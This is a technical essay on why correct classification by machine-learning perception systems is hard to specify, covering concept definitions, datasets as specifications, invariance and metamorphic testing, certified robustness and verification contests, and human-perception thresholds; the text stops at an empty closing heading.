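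The usual example in this field is the pedestrian. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) starts with Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot". This leaves out people in wheelchairs, whom a car must also avoid. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" includes them, but it also includes everyone sitting in another car. "Person" then needs a definition too, and the dictionary's is "human", which also has to be defined.

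Salay and Czarnecki describe the body instead. In their example, an object is a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. They also write the condition in logic, without the posture. An image meets it if it shows an object with parts $l, l', t, a, a', h$ such that

$$\text{Leg}(l) \wedge \text{Leg}(l') \wedge \text{Torso}(t) \wedge \text{Arm}(a) \wedge \text{Arm}(a') \wedge \text{Head}(h) \wedge \text{Connected}(l, l', t, a, a') \wedge l \neq l' \wedge a \neq a',$$

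where $\wedge$ means "and". (As printed, the formula doesn't require the head to be attached to anything.)

The formula uses terms such as "leg" and "head", but a computer receives only a grid of pixels. Someone still has to define those terms using pixels, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian" that way. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a wire frame with movable joints, which a program can fit to an image and a person can inspect. This helps, but the program they cite still learns part of its model from examples.

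Correct classification is hard to write down because people disagree about the boundaries of a category, nobody knows how to define the category in terms of pixels, and the right answer depends on what the classification will be used for.

### Disputed categories

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the things people call games have no single feature in common. Board games, ball games and card games share overlapping similarities, like members of a family. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. If people's categories work like this, a short list of required features will often get unusual cases wrong. People can still agree on unusual cases, as everyone who knows about penguins agrees that they are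 birds.

Annotators working on ReImageNet kept asking questions that the guidelines didn't answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. Volkov and colleagues had expected that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines before they started, but they had to revise the guidelines and class definitions repeatedly during the work.

The team handled such cases by adding marks to the labels. A toy gun gets the same label as a real one, plus the mark "rendition", which also covers drawings and sculptures. A face in a mirror is marked "reflection". Anyone using the labels can then decide whether to count these images. Excluding all renditions would leave the class "triceratops" empty, since no photograph of a live one exists. The choice affects overall scores only slightly, because the 410 single-class images marked as renditions are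 about 1% of all single-class images, though all ten models scored 1 to 10 points lower on them.

Other definitions changed because a class's pictures didn't match its name. The class "ear" officially means a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. These are errors in collecting the pictures rather than vague categories, since a tiger is clearly not a house cat. Some classes, such as "tennis ball", needed only a brief definition. Vagueness is a problem for some classes and is probably one reason why careful relabellings of ImageNet disagree, but it doesn't explain why nobody can write a rule for a clear class like "tennis ball".

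Carmakers have the same kind of dispute. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies. One interviewee described annotators who had to record whether another vehicle was in their own car's lane. The annotators were confused about what to answer when their car was changing lanes or the road had double lines.

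### From a concept to pixels

Traffic regulations fix the shape, colour and wording of a stop sign, so people rarely disagree about what one is. Yet Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody has a usable specification that picks out all the images containing stop signs and no others.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The same stop sign produces very different numbers at noon and at dusk, or when a branch covers half of it. "A red octagon with white letters" is a good description for a person, but to turn it into a rule for those numbers, a programmer would have to say which numbers count as red in poor light and what an octagon looks like from the side. Delseny and colleagues call this distance between a concept and the available data a semantic gap.

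Training produces a network that maps pixels to labels such as "stop sign" without anyone writing down the rule. The mapping is spread over a very large number of learned parameters, which nobody can read as a definition and check.

### What the answer is for

Berry imagines a program that searches for stop signs in 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain a stop sign. Its recall, the share of stop-sign images it finds, is 190/200, or 95%. Its precision, the share of returned images that contain a stop sign, is 190/400, or 47.5%.

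This result is useful to someone collecting pictures to train another program, who can check 400 images instead of 1,000 and throw out the mistakes. But in a self-driving car, nobody has time to check. The program wrongly returned 210 of the 800 images without a stop sign, so a car that met the same mix of scenes would stop needlessly at about one in four places without a sign, and the driver behind might run into it. Berry concludes that a specification has to state what the program will be used for, as well as the measures and their acceptable values.

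A change of purpose can also change the category itself. A security guard may want an alarm for a realistic toy gun, while a toy shop sorting its catalogue does not. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) separates a "concept specification", which lists what a system should perceive, from a "performance specification", which sets how far away the system must perceive it and with how much uncertainty.

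*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains written requirements for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The detector must find pedestrians within 50 metres, whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. The requirements leave out people sitting or lying on the road. A car shouldn't hit them either, so this exclusion reflects the limits of the design rather than what anyone means by "pedestrian".

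### Is the dataset the specification?

One answer is that engineers' labelled examples are already a specification. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), machine-learning engineers specify "pedestrian" through the examples in a training set. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020), Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues call training data an "implicit specification" and want engineers to check that it is complete and correct. They concede that nobody has made this requirement mathematically precise.

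Completeness can't mean listing every input. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an image can take 256 values, there are

$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

possible images. It has to mean that the dataset includes enough examples of every relevant kind of image, and then someone has to say what the kinds are. An engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed didn't know how to do this for child pedestrians. Should the team divide them by size in the picture, by surroundings, or in some other way? A list of kinds is itself a description of the task, which is what the dataset was meant to replace.

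Checking whether a label is correct raises a similar problem, because the label has to be compared with something. Volkov and colleagues could reject the label "pier" for a picture of a suspension bridge because they knew what a pier was. If ImageNet's labels were the whole specification, "pier" would be correct by definition, and so would the roughly 6,000 other labels they rejected.

Testing also becomes circular when the training data serve as the specification. Salay and Czarnecki note that training makes a network "correct by construction" with respect to those data, as far as the model and the learning method allow. A program that only stored every training image with its label would meet the specification perfectly but be useless on new images. Testing on unseen images would reveal this failure, but a network that recognises cows by the grass could still pass. Such a test can show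 that a network agrees with more data of the same kind, but not that the data express what people wanted.

This argument applies only to treating the dataset as the whole specification. Delseny and colleagues mainly propose using data to supplement written requirements, although they think that data may sometimes be the only specification available. Combining the two is more promising, because examples can convey what nobody has put into words, and people can check the examples against the written requirements. ReImageNet's annotators did this by basing their definitions on each class's images. A drawback is that their definitions describe the validation images, and the team warns that they may not fit the training images.

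### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose writing down as much of the specification as possible. The resulting partial specification is a set of properties that every correct model must have but that do not determine every answer. Each property can cover infinitely many inputs, which no dataset can do. They describe four main kinds of property. Here $F$ is the model, $x$ an image, $g$ a change to the image and $g'$ a change to the answer.

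| Kind of property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition $C$ | If $x$ meets $C$, then $F(x) = \text{yes}$ | A standing object with a head, torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian |
| Necessary condition $C$ | If $F(x) = \text{yes}$, then $x$ meets $C$ | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall |
| Invariance | $F(g(x)) = F(x)$ | Moving a pedestrian within the picture leaves the answer the same |
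| Equivariance | $F(g(x)) = g'(F(x))$ | Mirroring a picture of an arrow changes the answer from "left" to "right" |

The two conditions have exceptions. A shop mannequin has all the listed body parts, and a person on stilts can be taller than 8 feet. Salay and Czarnecki say only that the conditions hold with high likelihood. Checking them also requires a program that can find legs or estimate heights, so the grounding problem remains. The conditions can still catch some errors. For example, a monitor in the car could raise an alarm when the detector reports a pedestrian who seems to be 10 feet tall.

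An invariance can avoid the grounding problem, because a program can shift a picture by one pixel without knowing what a pedestrian is. A tester then compares the model's two answers and needs no answer key. But it is easy to state an invariance too broadly. Suppose that $g$ moves everything one pixel to the right and fills the gap with black, and that the property must hold for every image. Then

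$$F(x) = F(g(x)) = F(g(g(x))) = \dots = F(\text{black image}),$$

because enough shifts push the whole picture out of the frame. Every image would have to get the same answer as a black one. The property needs a limit, such as "while the pedestrian stays in the picture", which brings back the undefined word. In practice, a tester can choose pictures with a person near the middle and shift them by a few pixels. Salay and Czarnecki also want answers to be invariant to snow, lighting and season, but these are harder to test because no simple operation on pixels turns summer into winter.

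A model can satisfy such properties and still be wrong. A model that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies every invariance, and one that always confuses left with right satisfies the mirror property for arrows. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found something similar when it tested how well real models read the directions of symbols on eye charts. Every model passed a check of internal consistency, but their accuracies ranged from 43% to 97%. The study used only seven charts, so the exact figures may not hold for other images.

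Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar view of what is possible. They think it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify formally a task that imitates human perception, and they suggest specifying the whole system around the network instead. But they also list many properties that people can state for a network. In one of these, semantic invariance, someone sorts the possible inputs into groups $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and requires

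$$F(x) = F(x') \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ are in the same group.}$$

For a car detector, a group could contain all the versions of one photograph that differ in the car's size or position. The property doesn't determine which answer is right for the group. Another property, monotonicity, requires that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. For example, if a bank's network approves a loan for one applicant, it should also approve it for an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income.

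A tester can find an error in a sorting program from one input and its output, but has to compare at least two runs to find a violation of invariance or monotonicity. Seshia and colleagues say that this does not make checking much harder in theory.

### Early evidence from language models

Testing properties is easier with text, because the input already consists of words. A program can replace "Cuba" with "Canada" exactly, while replacing one breed of dog with another in a photograph is much harder. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this advantage in CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The user lists abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

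- A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers, often made from a template. "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight" should both count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the place name in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive, which is a monotonicity property.

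Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive, negative or neutral, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. On a benchmark of film reviews, BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. But on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. The commercial services failed on at least 98% of these sentences. Google's service also failed 20.8% of the tests that changed only a place name.

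BERT and RoBERTa were trained on film reviews, so the switch to sentences about airlines may explain some of their failures. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to report tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can score well on sentences with negation and still fail on simple forms of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which had beaten human accuracy on a benchmark of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the two questions changed BERT's answer for 4.4% of the pairs and RoBERTa's for 2.2%. This result is harder to dispute because we can tell that one of the two answers is wrong each time without knowing which one is correct.

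CheckList also helped people find bugs. In an experiment, 18 people in three equal groups spent two hours testing BERT. Those without CheckList found 2.2 significant bugs on average, and those with its list of abilities and its templates found 6.2. The groups were small, and the participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though someone else later checked them and got nearly the same totals. Microsoft's team spent five hours applying CheckList to its own service, which it had already tested extensively, and found many new bugs.

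### What has followed

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied the idea on a larger scale. It checked 36 properties in about 550,000 tests on three language models. One simple property of this kind is that rewording the input should not change the answer. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and the failure rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the property. GPT-4 did best, failing 14%, but it is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

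Some of the failures were false alarms. Language is ambiguous, and a reworded question may no longer mean quite the same thing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, reports that the researchers examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. If that share were typical of all the violations, the models would have shown real faults in about 11% of the tests.

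*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) ran 51 tests of basic visual abilities on models that accept images. These tests work much like minimum functionality tests. The models averaged 69.5%, well above chance, but every model did worse than chance at matching shapes with hidden contours and at matching partly covered shapes.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that helps people look for groups of related failures. Each group is named in ordinary language, and the tool uses the failures found so far to look for harder images on the same topic. Users found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that did not adapt. Training a large ImageNet model further on these failures improved its accuracy on new images from the same groups, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.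 AdaVision doesn't need a definition of each group in pixels, because a person takes part in the testing.

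## Is it enough to require that similar images get the same answer?

In 2013 two research groups independently showed that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier change its answer, even when people can't see any difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) recounts how developers repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they stopped the known attacks, but stronger attacks then defeated them. Many researchers therefore want a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed.

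The property they try to prove is local robustness. A model $F$ is locally robust at an image $x$ if every image $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same answer as $x$:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \implies F(x') = F(x).$$

Giving similar images the same answer has become the most studied property of classifiers, largely because a program can measure the distance between two images without identifying what they show.

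The distance can be defined in several ways. With every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the two usual choices are

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

The first is the maximum-change distance. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets every value in the picture change by up to 8 levels at once. The second is the Euclidean distance, which limits the combined change across the whole picture. With $\varepsilon = 36/255$, an attacker can change a single value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 picture by about 0.65 levels each. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore allows very different changes under the two distances. *Formal Specifications for Neural Network Properties*, an online guide, advises against choosing the maximum-change distance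 without asking which changes matter in the application.

### How to prove it

There are too many nearby images to test one by one, so verification software calculates the range of values each part of the network can take.

Imagine a camera with two pixels and a network with two neurons. The network answers "plain" if the pixels are about equally bright and "edge" if they are not. It calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad m = 0.3 - h_1 - h_2,$$

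and answers "plain" when $m$ is positive. For the image $(0.5, 0.5)$, $m$ is 0.3. The table carries two sizes of maximum change through the network.

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| $h_1$, and likewise $h_2$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| $m$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $m$ stays positive, so the answer is "plain" for every image in the range and the proof is complete. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound is negative, so the calculation doesn't show whether the answer can change. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 0.2 at once, although one of them is always zero.

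Branching solves this. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ is at most 0.2, so $m$ is at least 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 0.2, so $m$ is again at least 0.1. The answer is "plain" in both cases, which proves robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. No proof exists for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, because the image $(0.7, 0.3)$ gives $m = -0.1$ and the answer "edge".

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases to check, so 30 such neurons can produce over a billion. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The best tools bound each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. This preserves some of the links between neurons, so the tools have fewer cases to check.

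Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. Suppose the scores move by at most $L$ for each unit of Euclidean distance, and the winning class leads the runner-up by $M$. The answer then cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With $L = 1$, a lead of 0.2 guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of about 0.141, or 36/255, from the image. Computing this guarantee takes only one run of the network, but limiting $L$ makes it harder to train an accurate network.

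### Proof by random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard version. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier.

Let $p$ be the chance that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

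$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts its cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 97.7\%$, the guaranteed distance is 1.

In practice, the program has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Guaranteeing a larger distance also takes many more noisy copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 copies get the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 99.3%, which guarantees a distance of 1.23. With 10,000 copies, again all agreeing, the distance would rise only to 1.60. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certifying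 images nearly ten times faster.

### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with proven robustness at a stated $\varepsilon$. The table gives recent results obtained without random sampling. The maximum-change figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and the Euclidean figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships.

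| Benchmark | Distance | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum change | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum change | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Making a model robust tends to lower its ordinary accuracy. The ImageNet model in the fifth row has two billion parameters, yet its ordinary accuracy is about the same as AlexNet's, a network from 2012. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model to certify a larger distance, and its ordinary accuracy was another 16 points lower. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that the best way to train such networks depends on whether the developer cares more about ordinary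 accuracy or about guarantees.

Smoothing can do much better on ImageNet. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it with ready-made models to certify 71% accuracy at a Euclidean $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, though with the probabilistic guarantee described above.

A certified accuracy is also only a lower bound, since the software may run out of time on an image for which a proof exists. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks with a maximum change of 2/255. The first has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the software timed out on 6.6% of the test images, so its true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The second, wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the software timed out on 14.3% of the images, so its true figure could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may be the more robust of the two even though its certified accuracy is lower.

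### The verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verification software. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the software must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2026 contest had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

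α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, won with 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code to their instructions.

These scores make the problem look closer to solved than it is. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points even if it leaves many problems unsolved. α,β-CROWN got 100 points on one benchmark by solving 38 of 60 problems, which came from CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet and had maximum changes of 1/255 to 8/255. Another benchmark tests whether networks that read traffic signs are robust to maximum changes of 1 to 15 levels. The most accurate of these networks gets 96% of ordinary German signs right. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. The benchmark uses only three images per network, so it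 doesn't show how common such failures are.

Verification software also contains bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, with a maximum change of 1/255, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the benchmark's makers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. They warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty tools. ACT also made ten errors elsewhere in the contest. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

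### Only the neighbourhoods of known images

A proof of local robustness shows only that an answer is stable. If a network classifies an image of a sidewinder as a horned viper, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it again depends on labelled examples and applies only to images close to them.

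New images are rarely that close. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. One test image of a 1 is at a maximum-change distance of 0.53 from the nearest training image, but an adversarial example that the paper's network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 from that training image. Any region around the training image in which the network can be proved correct must therefore stop well short of the test image. The paper also compares all pairs of images of the same digit, and even the closest pairs are much further apart than 0.05, the largest $\varepsilon$ in the 2021 competition.

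A more robust network would not solve this. Suppose two images with different correct answers are a distance $d$ apart. If each answer had to hold for every image within $d/2$, the image halfway between them would need both answers. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and distance is the largest change to any pixel, two images are at most 1 apart. No correct classifier can therefore be robust at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ around images of two different digits. Reaching Geng and colleagues' test image would require $\varepsilon = 0.53$.

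The example also shows that the distance is a poor match for what people mean by "similar". Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the side turns some black pixels white. The maximum-change distance is then about 1, the largest possible value, although a person sees the same digit in nearly the same place.

### When the answer ought to change

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, local robustness requires wrong answers. For example, the two-pixel network fails at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ because it answers "edge" for the image $(0.7, 0.3)$. That image does contain an edge, so a network that passed would be worse at the task.

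Choosing $\varepsilon$ more carefully doesn't always help, because a harmless change can be larger than one that alters the meaning. An MNIST picture has 784 values. Adding nine white pixels to the top of a 1 can turn it into a 7, and the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If every value in the original picture instead moves 0.15 towards grey, the distance is $0.15 \times \sqrt{784} = 4.2$, but the digit is still clearly a 1. Any Euclidean $\varepsilon$ large enough to cover the faded picture therefore also requires the answer "1" for the new 7. The maximum-change distance puts these two changes in the right order, at 1 for the new 7 and 0.15 for the faded picture, but it also gives a distance of 1 when the original 1 is merely shifted by one pixel.

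Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this conflict in 2020. They made small changes to images that altered the class people saw, then tested networks on these images. Others had trained the networks to be robust to changes of that size and, in some cases, had proved that they were. The networks kept their old answers, which were now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against adversarial examples, which exploit a network's excessive sensitivity, worsened the excessive invariance that these images exploit.

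The conflict hardly matters when changes are limited to 2/255, because almost none of them alter what a picture shows. But a requirement limited to such small changes does not cover fog, a new camera angle or a different whippet. Researchers have tried to justify allowing larger changes by measuring how much alteration people tolerate.

### Regions defined by the network itself

Geng and colleagues propose dropping the distance and using the network's internal behaviour to decide which images belong together. Each hidden neuron in their networks is either on, with a positive value, or off. For a digit such as 1, let $a_k$ be the share of its training images that switch on neuron $k$. The digit's activation pattern consists of two sets of neurons:

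$$\text{on} = \{k : a_k \ge \delta\}, \qquad \text{off} = \{k : a_k \le 1 - \delta\}.$$

An image follows the pattern if it switches on every neuron in the first set and none in the second. The remaining neurons can be on or off. Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the sets, so fewer images follow the pattern, as the results for the digit 1 show.

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
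|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For $\delta = 0.99$, Geng and colleagues proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The proof therefore covers 84% of the test images of a 1, whereas neighbourhoods of the training images covered none. The 84% figure applies only to this digit, although the paper's summary gives it as the figure for MNIST. For the other nine digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their own digit's pattern.

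The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. The team combined the patterns with a maximum change of 0.12 and succeeded for three of seven images. Each proof ruled out only one wrong class. The team also says that the region contains "garbage" images, which don't show anything recognisable.

The main objection is that the definition of a correct answer depends partly on the network being tested. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass. Its pattern for "cow" will consist largely of neurons that respond to grass, and software may well prove that every image following this pattern gets the answer "cow". The proof would be valid even though the network relies on grass to identify cows. A second trained network would have a different pattern, and so a different definition of a cow.

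In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, a test image labelled 7 follows their pattern for 1, and they suggest that the label is wrong. They may be right, since the image is ambiguous to people too. But someone has to look at the image to decide, because the pattern can't be used to check whether it is itself correct.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds similar rules automatically. The tool records the neurons' values at one layer for many images, then trains a decision tree on those values to predict the network's answer, or whether that answer is correct. Each path through the tree gives a rule of the form "if these neurons' values are within these limits, the answer is 5". On test images, one rule for correctly recognised 5s was right every time it applied and covered 78% of them. A rule for 2s was right 95% of the time but covered only 18%.

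The tool then tries to prove a rule for every image in a region around the examples that follow it. If this fails, it narrows the permitted neuron values, and finally shrinks the region to a single image, where the proof is certain to succeed. A "proved" rule may therefore cover only one image, so a user has to check the size of the final region. Gopinath and colleagues call the rules "likely specifications of the model", which is accurate because they describe what the model does. The rules can still help find errors. Another rule identifies images that the network is likely to misclassify. It was right 80% of the time on test images and caught 30% of the errors, so a program could use such rules to request a human check.

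### Richer languages for properties

The field's focus on local robustness also comes from its tools. The standard language for verification problems, VNN-LIB, originally allowed little more than limits on the inputs and outputs of a single network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, present a language that can describe several networks at once. For example, an engineer who replaces a network $F_1$ with a smaller one, $F_2$, can require that

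$$|F_1(x) - F_2(x)| \le 0.125 \quad \text{for every permitted input } x.$$

CAISAR translates such a requirement into a form that nine existing verification tools can handle, partly by merging the networks into one. It can also include steps such as rescaling an image before classification in the specification. Engineers often leave these steps out, so a proof may apply to a slightly different program from the one in use. VNN-LIB now offers some of this too, since version 2.0, released in 2026, supports several networks.

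Combining networks also lets engineers describe realistic changes instead of a distance between pixels. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the software must prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. These proofs cover only the slants that the generator can produce, so someone has to check the generator too. Another benchmark covers camera movements in a room. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 problems, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

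A richer language can therefore state more requirements, but the grounding problem remains. To require in CAISAR that every picture of a whippet gets the answer "whippet", an engineer would need another network to recognise whippets, and that network would have learned from labelled examples too.

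## Can human perception set the standard?

Local robustness needs a limit on how much an image may change, and pixel distance gives no good reason for choosing one. Human perception could provide a reason: if people can still recognise a car in a photograph through frost or noise, a classifier should too. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into requirements that a program can check. A contest announced in 2018 went further and required that a classifier never confidently contradict people on any image they all agree about.

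### Testing without an answer key

Hu and colleagues built on metamorphic testing, a way of checking software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester picks a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, makes a new input from an old one, runs the program on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. For example, the sine of $x$ always equals the sine of $\pi - x$. If a program gives clearly different values for the two, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the correct value. Swapping the order of two questions, which changed some of BERT's answers, was a metamorphic test.

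With images, the relation is usually that a change should not alter the answer, and the tester has to decide how large a change is fair. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, a short forerunner of the 2022 paper, Hu, Salay and colleagues used a formula that predicts whether people can see a change. For one street scene, the formula predicted that people would not see random noise with a variance of up to 0.067. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLO v4, a program that finds objects in images, mistake a sign for a traffic light. It also made the program find a car it had missed before, which a test for unchanged answers would count as a failure too, even though it is an improvement.

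### The human-tolerated range

The 2022 paper also covers changes that people can see. To put different changes on one scale, Hu and colleagues define the visual change between an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$ as

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{VSNR}(x, x') = \infty \text{ or } \text{VIF}(x, x') > 1, \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

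VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives a change. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 if the change makes the image clearer. VSNR, or visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite if people could not see the change. The scale based on these two measures runs from 0, for no visible harm, to 1, for an image with nothing left to recognise. Camera or software settings would make a worse scale, because the same setting affects different pictures differently. For example, brightening can reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph.

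Hu and colleagues chose eight image changes that could cause accidents, such as blur, frost and noise. About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk then labelled pictures "car" or "not car". They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. For each change, the team collected five answers per picture for 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures and their originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

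The team sorted the altered pictures by amount of visual change and looked for the point, $t_c$, where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. Changes up to $t_c$ form the human-tolerated range. A second threshold, $t_p$, marks where people's answers begin to differ significantly from the answers for the originals.

| Change to the image | Accuracy holds up to ($t_c$) | Answers hold up to ($t_p$) |
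|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower thresholds for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.)

People tolerate far larger changes than those in verification contests, but the ranges apply only to this task and this kind of image. On the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, $t_c$ for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. Someone who can still recognize a car through heavy noise may not be able to tell one terrier from another.

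### Two requirements

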